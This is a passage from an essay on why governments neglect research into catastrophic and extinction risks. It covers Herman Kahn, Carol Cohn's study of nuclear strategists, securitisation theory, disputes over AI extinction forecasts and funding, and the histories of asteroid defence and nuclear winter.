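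For the public, the expected toll is 0.001 × 800 million, or 800,000 deaths a year. This is a long-run average, and in nearly every year the number would be zero. If a programme costing $100 million a year cut the risk by a tenth, it would save an expected 80,000 lives a year, at $1,250 each. If the same money spent on counter-terrorism reliably saved 100 people a year, the cost would be $1 million each. Counter-terrorism would still be the better choice for the official's career, because foiled plots lead to arrests and court cases that her superiors can see.

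In this example, the official neglects the catastrophe programme because her posting is short and success would be invisible, not because most of the people saved would be foreigners. A purely national calculation would still favour the programme. Suppose she works for the British government and counts only British lives, and the deaths would fall evenly across the world. The catastrophe programme would then save around 700 British lives a year in expectation, seven times as many as the counter-terrorism programme would save even if everyone it saved were British.

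The figures are invented, and a reasonable person may prefer 100 certain rescues to a small chance of preventing a huge disaster. But the gap between the two programmes is so large that only a very strong preference for certainty would justify choosing the rescues. The official need not be lazy or prejudiced to make a choice that leaves the public much worse off.

### Herman Kahn's two audiences

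Nuclear war fits most of these norms easily. During the Cold War, the threat came from an enemy state with known weapons, and the armed services had the money and authority to prepare and plenty of work to do. Nuclear war lacked a precedent, so strategists had to rely on argument. Herman Kahn, one of the most influential of them, appalled much of the public but was still briefing generals.

Kahn trained as a physicist and joined RAND in 1947. *Nuclear Philosopher* (Washington Examiner, 2005), Edmund Levin's review of Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi's book about Kahn, sets out his reasoning. People called thermonuclear war unthinkable because it threatened both superpowers with annihilation. But deterrence works only if the enemy believes the threat, and a state cannot make a believable threat without considering how it would carry it out. Eisenhower's policy was to threaten an all-out nuclear strike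 in response to any serious provocation. Kahn thought this was crazy, since nobody would believe the threat in the case of a limited Soviet attack or an invasion of Western Europe. He wanted options for a limited war, particularly strikes on military targets.

Kahn's book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) grew out of three-day briefings for analysts and officers. One table, headed "Tragic But Distinguishable Postwar States", listed outcomes from two million deaths upwards. Kahn argued that with enough preparation, including a massive civil defence programme, most survivors could lead normal and happy lives. Ghamari-Tabrizi found those plans far-fetched, and many readers found them monstrous. But the table made nuclear war a problem that planners could act on. If every nuclear war would kill everyone, a planner has no reason to prepare for anything after deterrence fails, but the difference between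 two million deaths and 100 million is worth working on.

The public reaction was close to the one extinction researchers fear. In *Scientific American*, James R. Newman called the book a moral tract on mass murder and asked whether Kahn really existed. Times Higher Education's *Prophet of doom who saw hell on earth* recalls that Kahn's casual mentions of tens of millions of casualties upset Americans who did not want to think about them. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) took lines directly from the book, and the idea of a Doomsday Machine. In The New York Review of Books, a writer described Kahn's image as a "mad scientist" and noted that people had seen him briefing generals and lecturing to ladies' clubs.

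The officers had less reason to be shocked. Levin reports in the Washington Examiner that Kahn's ideas were mainstream at RAND and that only his style, with its jokes about nuclear war, set him apart. Like Goffman's boy in the library, Kahn was disgraced before one audience by behaviour that was professionally normal before another. He also had an institution behind him and a customer for the work, both of which an independent scholar producing the same casualty tables would have lacked.

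Specialists had more technical objections. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) suggests that Kahn lost most of his audience in the details, such as a ladder of escalation with 44 rungs. It adds that the Cold War literature on escalation relied heavily on rational choice, although people might not choose rationally once somebody had used a nuclear weapon. Reason's *On Herman Kahn* (2005) quotes the editor Norman Podhoretz as saying that he would sooner send a sceptic to Kahn than to the pacifists to show that the balance of terror offered no security.

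Kahn's most lasting contribution may have been a way of talking about strategy. *Herman Kahn and the Bomb* (2014), a blog post with extracts from a history of the strategists, describes his main purpose as "to create a vocabulary" in which people could discuss strategic questions comfortably. Carol Cohn went to learn that vocabulary two decades after Kahn's work.

### Saying "stability" instead of "peace"

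In the summer of 1984, Cohn was one of 48 college teachers, ten of them women, at a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons and strategy. She then spent a year at the host university's centre for defence technology and arms control, where she attended lectures, talked to analysts and interviewed students. She had expected cold-blooded men and was surprised to like many of them.

Much of what Cohn heard was euphemism. A "countervalue attack" meant the destruction of cities, and dead civilians were "collateral damage". A "clean bomb" released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation. When she asked well-informed questions in ordinary English, the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. When she switched to terms such as "escalation dominance", they drew her into long discussions, but she found it harder and harder to raise her own concerns.

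In Cohn's account, anyone who said "peace" immediately sounded like a soft-headed activist. The nearest equivalent was "strategic stability", which referred to the numbers and types of weapons on each side rather than to political or social conditions. The strategists regarded moral questions as separate and outside their expertise, though they did not call them invalid.

Cohn's best example of how this language worked is an arms control proposal to limit every missile to one warhead. Destroying an enemy missile in its silo takes roughly two warheads. If each side had 1,000 missiles and one side fired them all at the other's silos, it would destroy about 500 and have none left, while its victim would still have about 500. Charles Krauthammer, the analyst she quotes, concluded that "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed". Yet a thousand nuclear explosions would have devastated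 the victim's country, while the aggressor's would be untouched. Cohn understood the sentence only when she realised that it described the condition of the weapons, not the people.

Cohn's criticism is a little unfair to the calculation, which was meant to find out whether a leader in a crisis would be tempted to strike first. Removing that temptation could save millions of lives. The criticism is stronger against analysts who discuss only the number of missiles, because they may never ask whether the weapons protect anybody, or whether a country would be safer without them.

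She also noticed that jokes could be useful. The strategists called the aircraft from which the president would supposedly direct a nuclear war "kneecap", after its initials, NEACP. Few of them believed that the president would have time to board it or that its communications would work, but joking about the plan allowed them to keep working on it. By contrast, the laughter at the White House briefing in 2023 made extinction harder to discuss. Insiders can laugh at their own subject without endangering it, especially when it is already funded.

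Cohn was a single observer at one centre, and she already opposed nuclear weapons. Her examples of the vocabulary are easy to check against published work, but her claim that learning it reduces fear rests largely on her own experience. Four decades later, Larkin (2025), a nuclear scholar, reports something similar in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*. She found that she had to master the language to enter the field, then caught herself becoming frustrated with newcomers who recoiled from it. She had read Cohn as a student, so she may have known what to look for. Larkin also once saw nuclear professionals come close to a fistfight over the morality of civilian deaths in a "limited" exchange, which suggests that people in the field are not always detached.

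In this setting, a researcher who speaks of "humanity's survival" sounds out of place, much as someone who says "peace" does. Strategists can discuss a hundred million deaths as an output of a calculation about forces, but a visitor who cites the same deaths as a reason to question the policy seems not to belong in the discussion.

### Security for humankind

One response is to keep the urgency of security policy but change what it protects. The idea draws on securitisation theory, developed in the 1990s by Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde, known as the Copenhagen School. The theory describes how an issue becomes a security issue. Someone in a position to speak for security declares that a danger threatens the survival of something valued, called the referent object, and calls for exceptional measures. If the audience accepts the claim, the issue moves out of normal politics and "beyond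 the established rules of the game", in the school's words as quoted in *A Well-Intentioned Curse?*, an E-International Relations essay on climate policy. The theory explains why some real dangers get this treatment and others, perhaps equally serious, do not.

In *Existential Security*, the political scientist Nathan Sears (2020) proposed humankind as the referent object. He was concerned with dangers of human origin that could cause anything from the collapse of civilisation to extinction. He argued that neither national security nor human security suited these dangers, and that a national security approach could make them worse. In an arms race, for example, each state arms for its own protection and the danger to everyone grows. His alternative, "existential security", would put the survival of humanity at the centre of policy.

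Sears later tried to explain why governments had not already done this. According to *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that applies his work to AI, he argued in his 2023 thesis that appeals to protect the nation had repeatedly won out over appeals to protect humanity. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, similarly find that no attempt to treat nuclear weapons or climate change as a security threat to all humanity has yet succeeded. They examined the talks on international control of atomic energy in the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992. In both, they argue, policymakers in a world of sovereign states tended to regard the danger as something humanity could live with indefinitely. Two failures cannot establish how often such attempts fail, but they suggest that stating the danger clearly is not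 enough.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credit Sears with the first explicit theory of security in existential risk studies, but question whether success would be desirable. Their main objection is that humanity cannot speak for itself, so someone has to decide who counts as humanity, what threatens it and which measures are necessary. In practice, that is likely to be a powerful state, and existential security could then serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They point out that governments have often justified wars and interventions as protecting human life, and that earlier ideas of who was fully human excluded people whom colonisers called savages.

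They also distinguish a threat, which implies a fairly direct path to harm, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. If officials may take emergency measures against risks, they could try to control almost any activity that might someday contribute to a catastrophe. Their example is Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they say points towards worldwide surveillance and pre-emptive policing. The concern also applies to non-Western powers. *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, a book on Chinese security discourse, examines how talk of threats to humanity, civilisation or nature has affected China's domestic and foreign politics.

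Sears had a good case that the existing frameworks fit these dangers badly, but a new referent object would remove only one of the obstacles. The British official in the two-year posting already had enough reason to act counting only British lives. If her minister told her that she now protected humankind, she would still leave after two years with no visible result, and she would still depend on a national treasury because there is none for humankind as a whole.

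Hobson and Corry's objection is stronger against some measures than others. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom recommended pre-emptive action against another country's dangerous technology as a last resort. A state that did this would be the judge in its own case, which is what worries Hobson and Corry. Tracking asteroids or storing food against failed harvests gives nobody comparable power. No government has adopted existential security as its doctrine, so their evidence comes from older interventions in the name of humanity. They have identified a serious hazard without showing how likely it is.

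Securitisation also suits rare dangers poorly in practice. It describes how leaders obtain exceptional measures, but a catastrophe with a 1-in-1,000 annual chance calls for modest attention every year while the danger lasts. A permanent budget and an official with a clear mandate would probably achieve more than declaring an emergency, and a government can provide both without claiming to act for all humanity.

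## How much of the scepticism is justified?

An official with a clear mandate, a permanent budget and twenty years in her post might still ignore catastrophic risk research because she thinks it is wrong. Some objections concern the researchers' claims and methods, while others concern their associates, including their donors. Critics tend to raise both, since anyone who distrusts the donors will also look harder at the numbers, but the two kinds of objection need different answers. Much of the published criticism is about AI, although several of the arguments apply equally to engineered pandemics.

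### Numbers without a track record

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to governments acting on extinction forecasts, though not to forecasting as an academic exercise. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes those people a reason they can examine, and that a number alone is not enough. In their view, a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

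One way to estimate a risk is to generalise from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. There is no comparable class for extinction caused by AI, and we can learn little from the Industrial Revolution or the extinction of other species about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine. Another way is to reason from a reliable theory. This works fairly well for asteroids, but nobody has a theory of that quality for AI. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help to show how much dust would ruin the world's harvests.

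That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting ordinary political questions, spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI specialist put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Few of them changed their estimates much. The tournament predates most of the AI systems now in use, so repeating it might give different figures.

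A good record on other questions cannot settle who is right about a small risk, because scoring rules barely penalise exaggerating one. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports the true probabilities, and the other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so she gives a one-in-a-million danger a probability ten thousand times too high. They disagree about only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. If her floor is ε, the average gap between their scores under the common logarithmic rule is of order ε², while chance affects each score far more. Telling them apart by their scores therefore takes roughly 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or 100 million when ε is 0.01. Under the Brier score, which squares the errors, it takes about a trillion.

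This shows only that nobody could detect an exaggeration. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters have exaggerated the risk, since people who think AI is enormously powerful are more likely to study it. They leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. Yet they also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. As a reader commented beneath the essay, that confidence is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument.

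### Acting without an exact figure

Huw Price, who described the reputation trap, replies that rough probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the options. His example in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman asked the agency's engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. These figures differ by a factor of 1,000, whereas the tournament's two medians differ by a factor of eight. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, which showed that the engineers were about right, but no comparable record can settle a dispute about the risk of extinction.

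Intelligence agencies also rely on subjective probabilities. When President Obama had to decide in 2011 whether to raid a compound in Pakistan, his advisers' estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was inside ranged from about 40 to 95 percent, and he ordered the raid anyway. There was no reference class of similar compounds, but the analysts had surveillance of this one, and the raid soon showed whether bin Laden was there.

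American analysts use a common scale for likelihood, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, whose lowest band, "almost no chance", covers 1 to 5 percent. The scale suits questions such as whether a government will fall this year. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction, 0.38 percent, is below that band and the specialists' median, 3 percent, is inside it, so an analyst might use the same phrase for both. But the two probabilities could justify very different policies if the outcome is extinction. The directive also tells analysts to state their confidence separately from the likelihood, and extinction forecasters could usefully do the same. Giving a range of 0.4 to 3 percent and stating that confidence in it is low is more honest than reporting either number alone.

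How much the disagreement matters depends on the decision. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, and that each measure below would reduce its probability by a tenth. A measure then breaks even when the probability of catastrophe equals the measure's cost divided by $10 trillion.

| Measure | Invented cost | Break-even probability |
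|---|---|---|
| A team to test advanced AI systems | $100 million | 0.001% |
| A licensing scheme | $20 billion | 0.2% |
| A temporary halt to the largest training runs | $200 billion | 2% |

The median superforecaster and the median AI specialist should both support the testing team and the licensing scheme, and should disagree only about the halt. An official could therefore fund the team without deciding whose estimate is better, though she would have to decide before ordering the halt. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

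The same arithmetic shows why they worry. If someone values the loss at a thousand times more, because it includes future generations, the halt becomes worthwhile at a probability of 0.002 percent. If the loss is large enough, any probability, however small, can justify almost anything. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger takes Pascal's wallet by promising him an astronomical reward. Price replies that decision-makers should rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. His second point does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt those probabilities.

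Price also puts the burden of proof on those who would dismiss the danger, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who would restrict AI. Both can be right, because looking into a warning sacrifices little compared with closing down a line of research.

### Whose catastrophe is it?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) think the field has gone most wrong on the size of the loss. They criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs. Transhumanism holds that moving beyond present human biology has value. Total utilitarianism holds that we should maximise total well-being, so that more happy lives make a better world. Strong longtermism holds that, at least in some situations, we ought to choose whatever is best for the very distant future.

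They argue that the field's standard definitions of existential risk measure catastrophe by lost future value rather than deaths, and that this measure depends on the three beliefs. Hardly anyone holds all three, so advice that relies on the definitions imposes a small group's values on everybody else. Their best example is a society that lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's original definition counts this as an existential catastrophe, as it does extinction in a nuclear war. He also assumed a 1 percent chance of 10⁵⁴ future people, which makes cutting extinction risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point worth 10³² expected lives. A defence official who hears this reasoning has good reason to distrust any policy that depends on it.

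Cremer and Kemp concede that an unrepresentative belief may still be true. Their evidence about who holds the beliefs is uneven. One survey found that under a quarter of philosophers favour consequentialism, the family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. Another found that 90 percent of transhumanists were male, but it dates from 2007 and covered 760 members of one association, so it is weak evidence about people who now work on pandemics. Many recommendations also do not depend on the three beliefs. The official who counted only British lives had enough reason to fund a programme against a danger with a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring each year. Cremer and Kemp's objection is much stronger when researchers rank one danger above another by its effect on the far future, or treat slower technological progress as a disaster in itself.

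Cremer and Kemp's criticism of the field's risk analysis would probably appeal more to an emergency planner. In many texts, researchers list hazards (AI, pandemics, asteroids) and consider whether each could kill everyone. Specialists in disasters and climate also study how exposed people are, how vulnerable their systems are, and what harm the response might do. Cremer and Kemp give the example of cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. If a war or a solar flare stopped the spraying while it was masking a great deal of warming, temperatures would rise sharply and quickly. Someone who scored the war, the flare and the spraying separately would miss this danger and might judge the spraying fairly safe.

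Cremer and Kemp worry most about the response. Like Hobson and Corry, they warn that fear of extinction could justify extreme measures, and they point to the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons as a lasting example. They cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency provisions had higher death tolls, even allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. This is a correlation, and governments may have used more emergency powers where things were already going badly.

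They propose bringing more kinds of people into the research and putting its recommendations before assemblies of ordinary citizens. An assembly seems well suited to deciding which risks are worth taking, but it could not establish whether a particular virus could be engineered. Some of the relevant details are also too dangerous to discuss in public, a difficulty that security officials, who work with secrets every day, would notice at once.

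### What the field changed

People in the field took up the criticism, at least in writing. The Cambridge centre published *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022), which described a field at a crossroads that urgently needed to decide how to define itself. In May 2023 the Oxford and Cambridge institutes held a workshop on pluralism, which resulted in the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman, 2023). Its 18 signatories accepted that the field had not achieved the variety of methods and values it needed, and said that a few funders should not decide which approaches receive support. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) also declared its support for a pluralistic field.

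Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum were less impressed. One asked which missing approaches deserved consideration and called the statement applause-seeking. Another described the existential risk and effective altruism movements as overwhelmingly left-wing and asked how they might attract conservatives. Futerman thought the left-right division was too simple, but suggested developing an approach based on Edmund Burke's ideas. Appeal across party lines matters to security audiences because they serve both left-wing and right-wing governments and have to defend their budgets to legislators of every party.

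In March 2024 the Cambridge centre CSER published a statement of principles signed by 27 people (CSER, 2024). Kemp signed it, as did Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* Kemp and Cremer had criticised at length, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the donors they had named. The signatories called for openness about evidence and reasoning, and for everyone to have a say in how society responds to a threat. They did not set out a procedure for giving people that say, or promise any change in how the field is funded. Getting critics and the people they criticised to sign the same statement is an achievement, but there is little evidence so far that the statement has changed which studies get done.

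### Donors, movements and FTX

To show where the field's money comes from, Cremer and Kemp added up the grants made by Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, up to December 2021. They found more than $37 million for global catastrophic risks, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $196 million for potential risks from AI, though some of the AI grants were unrelated to extinction. Disputes over donors who pay the salaries of policy fellows raise the same concern inside government.

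A researcher's associations are a reason to doubt a claim only when readers have to take the researcher's judgement on trust. An astronomer working for a hostile government could recalculate the frequency of asteroid impacts, whoever paid for the original work. Nobody can check a forecaster's hunch about AI in this way, so it is fair to ask what sort of people become forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the forecasting community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, and that in AI safety circles a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause. If they are right, the estimates are weaker evidence than the number of forecasters would suggest.

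A longtermist's concern for future people affects how much they think a government should spend to stop a virus, but not how quickly the virus spreads. A transhumanist may also prefer to make a technology safe where someone else would ban it. Officials therefore have much more reason to ask about a researcher's values when they read the recommendations than when they read the epidemiology.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 raises mostly a question of trust. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's best-known supporters and was later convicted of fraud. The exchange's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had paid for work on pandemics and AI. It had also announced a contest for essays that might change its views on AI, and one entry shows how little a donor's character need matter to the research. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates put the risk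 of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent, below the contest's error bars of 7 to 35 percent, largely because of how he handled uncertainty that spans several orders of magnitude. This result did not support the donor's fears, and the discovery of the fraud did not make the calculation any more or less sound.

An official may reasonably ask why specialists in unlikely disasters did not protect themselves against one involving their own donor, and how easily insiders could object. In *How effective altruists ignored risk*, Cremer (2023) recalled that disagreeing with effective altruism's core assumptions had become "rather exhausting", though this is one critic's account. Donor influence is also not unique to this field, as Egeland and Pelopidas's survey of nuclear think tanks showed.

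### Old false alarms and present harms

The signatories of the Cambridge statement themselves cited some embarrassing history. Eminent academics once predicted that famines would kill hundreds of millions of people, and others insisted that humanity was "degenerating". The campaigns that followed did great harm to people whom experts judged unfit to make their own choices about having children.

Price argues that a low probability can justify attention. In the simplest version of this argument, a false alarm wastes only the effort spent on a review. The famine and degeneration scares show that people can also act on a mistaken warning, and the harm may be very large. A low standard of evidence makes sense for investigating a danger, but anyone who proposes coercive measures should have to meet a much higher one.

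Critics of AI extinction talk also say it draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and disinformation. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this argument. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords has said that apocalyptic concerns are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

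The distraction objection assumes that talk of extinction attracts attention and that this attention comes at the expense of present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both premises. In one version of the objection, extinction talk fuels hype and investment, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and for much of the fear. The paper accepts that some distraction could occur if people spoke only about abstract future systems and explicitly played down current harms.

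*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested how such narratives affect ordinary people, using three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, or how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

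The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, the headlines raised that concern slightly. In the second, participants rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, the only result that favours the critics. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

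*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a reply from the AI safety side, reads too much into this by treating the distraction claim as refuted. For the main finding, participants rated each danger separately, so they could give every one a high score without giving anything up, whereas a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon has to choose. Hoes herself was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the wider literature, also treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

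Price thinks the two concerns belong together because decisions about AI now will limit the choices available later. This is persuasive where one measure serves both purposes. For example, a team that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities might also test them for bias. The argument is less persuasive where the two concerns need different specialists and the budget covers only one.

### What research could settle

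The distraction objection is the easiest to test. A researcher could measure a ministry's staff hours, hearings and spending on present harms before and after it created a unit for catastrophic risks, and compare the change with that in similar ministries without one. Better methods could also answer much of the complaint about hazard lists. No study can establish how much future people matter, but researchers could report which of their recommendations hold if only people alive today count. Officials who reject longtermism could then use those and ignore the rest.

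Probabilities are harder to make credible because researchers have no reference class for something that has never happened. They can still publish their reasoning and estimate how much a particular policy would change the risk, which an official needs more than a headline figure. Presenting a guess more neatly could even do damage, because people interpret numbers so differently. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15 percent. They would call someone an optimist only if that person's estimate was about a thousand times lower.

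Rewording would not change who funds the research either. A government that suspects donors have influenced the findings could pay for its own assessment and choose analysts with no stake in the answer.

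## How did other dismissed dangers become ordinary policy business?

Governments have paid for their own assessments of several dangers that officials once laughed at or resisted. The United States has an office that watches for dangerous asteroids, and laws that fund defences against biological attack. But nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would chill the planet, has never had an office or a steady budget. Climate change was part of American defence plans for about fifteen years, until the Pentagon began to remove it in 2025.

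In *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases*, Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues (2019) compared three of these four warnings to learn how to warn governments about a biological catastrophe. In April and May 2018 they interviewed 20 people who had helped to raise the alarm about nuclear winter (seven), bioterrorism (seven) and climate change (six). The interviewees were judging their own campaigns, and the interviewers' institution, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, grew out of one of those campaigns. Much of the asteroid story comes from NASA staff and astronomers who took part in it, and they too have reasons to remember it as a success.

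### Asteroids and the "giggle factor"

In 1980 Luis Alvarez and his colleagues concluded that an asteroid had killed off the dinosaurs by throwing up enough dust to block the sunlight. The astronomers Sagan and Ostro later estimated that an asteroid would have to be about 1.5 kilometres wide to cause a global catastrophe. An impact of that size would end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people.

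*NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards*, a report by the agency's inspector general, expects an object more than a mile wide to hit Earth only once every several hundred thousand years. If such an impact killed a billion people every 500,000 years, the average would be 2,000 deaths a year.

Many senior people found asteroid defence funny. *Planetary Defense* (France, 2000), an essay by a US Air Force officer, called this the "giggle factor" and reported raised eyebrows at cocktail parties and congressional budget hearings. France wrote that even committed supporters joked about asteroid defence, though nobody would joke about preventing epidemics or genocide. The name of the main proposal, "Spaceguard", probably did not help, since it came from a science fiction novel by Arthur C. Clarke.

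In 1991, Congress asked NASA for a plan to search for near-Earth objects. The resulting report, Morrison (1992), called a comprehensive search the first step in any defence. It proposed six telescopes with mirrors about 2.5 metres wide, which would cost around $50 million to build and $10 million to $15 million a year to run. The network was never built, according to *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, a history by NASA staff members Landis, Johnson and Fast.

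In 1993 Lindley Johnson, who co-wrote that history, was an Air Force officer working on a study of what the service might need in 2020. He chose asteroids as his topic, and he told Financial Advisor that the others considered him "an outlier". Astronomers had just discovered that comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 would hit Jupiter the following year, and interest in his topic suddenly grew. *Preparing for Planetary Defense* (Johnson, 1995) records that after the impacts of July 1994, a House committee told NASA to work with the Defense Department on a plan to find every object larger than a kilometre within ten years. NASA set up a permanent programme in 1998 with the goal of finding 90 percent of them, and reached it at the end of 2010.

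The programme cost little, and for years it was underfunded. In 2000 NASA was years behind schedule because it had spent only $2 million a year on the search, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall*. It used old telescopes that few other astronomers wanted. In 2005 Congress set a harder goal of finding 90 percent of all objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but didn't provide enough money to meet it. ScienceBlog's *Report examines options for detecting and countering near-Earth objects* puts American spending a few years later at $4 million a year, less than half the lowest running cost in the 1992 plan, even before adjusting for inflation. When the deadline passed, more than 60 percent of these objects were still undiscovered. NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that NASA planned to launch in 2027, is meant to find most of the rest.

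In February 2013 an object about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*, by Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, connects the explosion to NASA's creation of its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. The office took its name from a phrase Johnson had coined in his Air Force thesis two decades earlier. On 26 September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. The aim, according to a review of the book published in The Space Review six weeks earlier, was to change the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit. The collision shortened that time by about half an hour.

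The system soon had a real case to handle. In the last days of 2024, observers on a NASA-funded telescope network spotted the asteroid 2024 YR4 (Zaleski, 2025, *Inside NASA's Mission to Defend Earth From Deadly Asteroids*). The initial estimated chance of a collision in 2032 was 1.3 percent (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026, *Enabling planetary defense*). American intelligence analysts would describe that as "almost no chance", but people were by then employed to track such objects. Further observations lowered the estimate to about 0.001 percent by mid-March 2025 (Milligan, 2025, *Why we are so scared of space*). Kendal and colleagues still think the episode showed a need for international agreements that governments could use at once if an asteroid were on course to hit.

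### Help from the weapons laboratories

Congress had also asked in 1991 how to stop an asteroid, and NASA took the question to people who built nuclear weapons. In January 1992 it sponsored a workshop at Los Alamos, one of the two laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and invited a few astronomers at the last minute. The Soviet Union had dissolved the month before, so many of the participants would have benefited from a new threat to work on.

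The astronomer David Morrison, who had led the Spaceguard study, was one of the guests. Morrison (2003) recalled that the meeting opened with a paper by Lowell Wood, a protégé of Edward Teller, the physicist best known for the hydrogen bomb. Wood claimed that objects 4 metres wide reach the ground and explode, killing hundreds of people a year on average. The astronomers explained that small asteroids break up in the atmosphere. (The Chelyabinsk object, about five times as wide as those Wood described, later killed nobody.) Nobody at the meeting asked the astronomers a question, and speaker after speaker then proposed ways to shoot down 4-metre asteroids. Some of the astronomers wondered whether it was a coincidence that these targets were about the size of an intercontinental missile.

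Teller suggested a bomb far larger than any in existence, which would have had no use on Earth. Morrison remembered the proposed increase as a factor of a million, while Discover's *How to Stop a Killer Asteroid* gives the factor as 10,000.

The two groups kept talking. Within months Teller accepted that small asteroids were not the problem, and by early 1993 he seemed reconciled to a search with ground-based telescopes. That April an Air Force colonel, Pete Worden, organised a meeting in Sicily that included Russian weapons scientists and American critics of missile defence. Everyone there agreed that the threat was real and that a survey was worthwhile, but they disagreed about whether to test nuclear deflection on real asteroids. Teller wanted to, partly because he thought winning international consent would take years. Nearly everyone else opposed this, and the final statement recorded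 that "many of us" thought such tests could wait.

Military support helped the astronomers in practical ways. Some early surveys used telescopes owned by the Air Force or by a laboratory that worked for it. Worden, by then a general at US Strategic Command, testified alongside Morrison at a House hearing (SpaceRef). But the suspicion lasted. Mellor (2007), in *Colliding Worlds*, linked asteroid research to the legitimisation of war in space, and a writer in Scientific American presented a NASA study of ways to divert asteroids as an argument against abolishing nuclear weapons.

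Carl Sagan had publicised a different worry, that anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that an asteroid would make a poor weapon because it is indiscriminate, hard to conceal and usable only once.

### Nuclear winter

In 1993, an editor hoped Sagan and Teller would write a joint chapter on asteroid policy. Teller was willing to have a co-author but unwilling to write with Sagan, because the two had fallen out over nuclear war and had been on opposite sides for ten years.

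In 1982 and 1983 Sagan and four colleagues modelled how a war between the superpowers would affect the atmosphere. They drew on Alvarez's work on dust and on two chemists' calculation of the smoke from burning forests and cities. In December 1983 they reported in *Science* that a war of several thousand megatons could cut daylight to a few percent of normal and cool the land to between −15 and −25 °C. A companion paper suggested that much of the world's animal and plant life might die out.

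Sagan had already announced the idea that October in *Parade*, a popular magazine, which let critics say he had gone to the public before other scientists had checked the work. They also objected to the scenarios. Sagan's group used a 5,000-megaton war as its reference case, and the companion paper used 10,000 megatons because its authors "wished to impress decision-makers".

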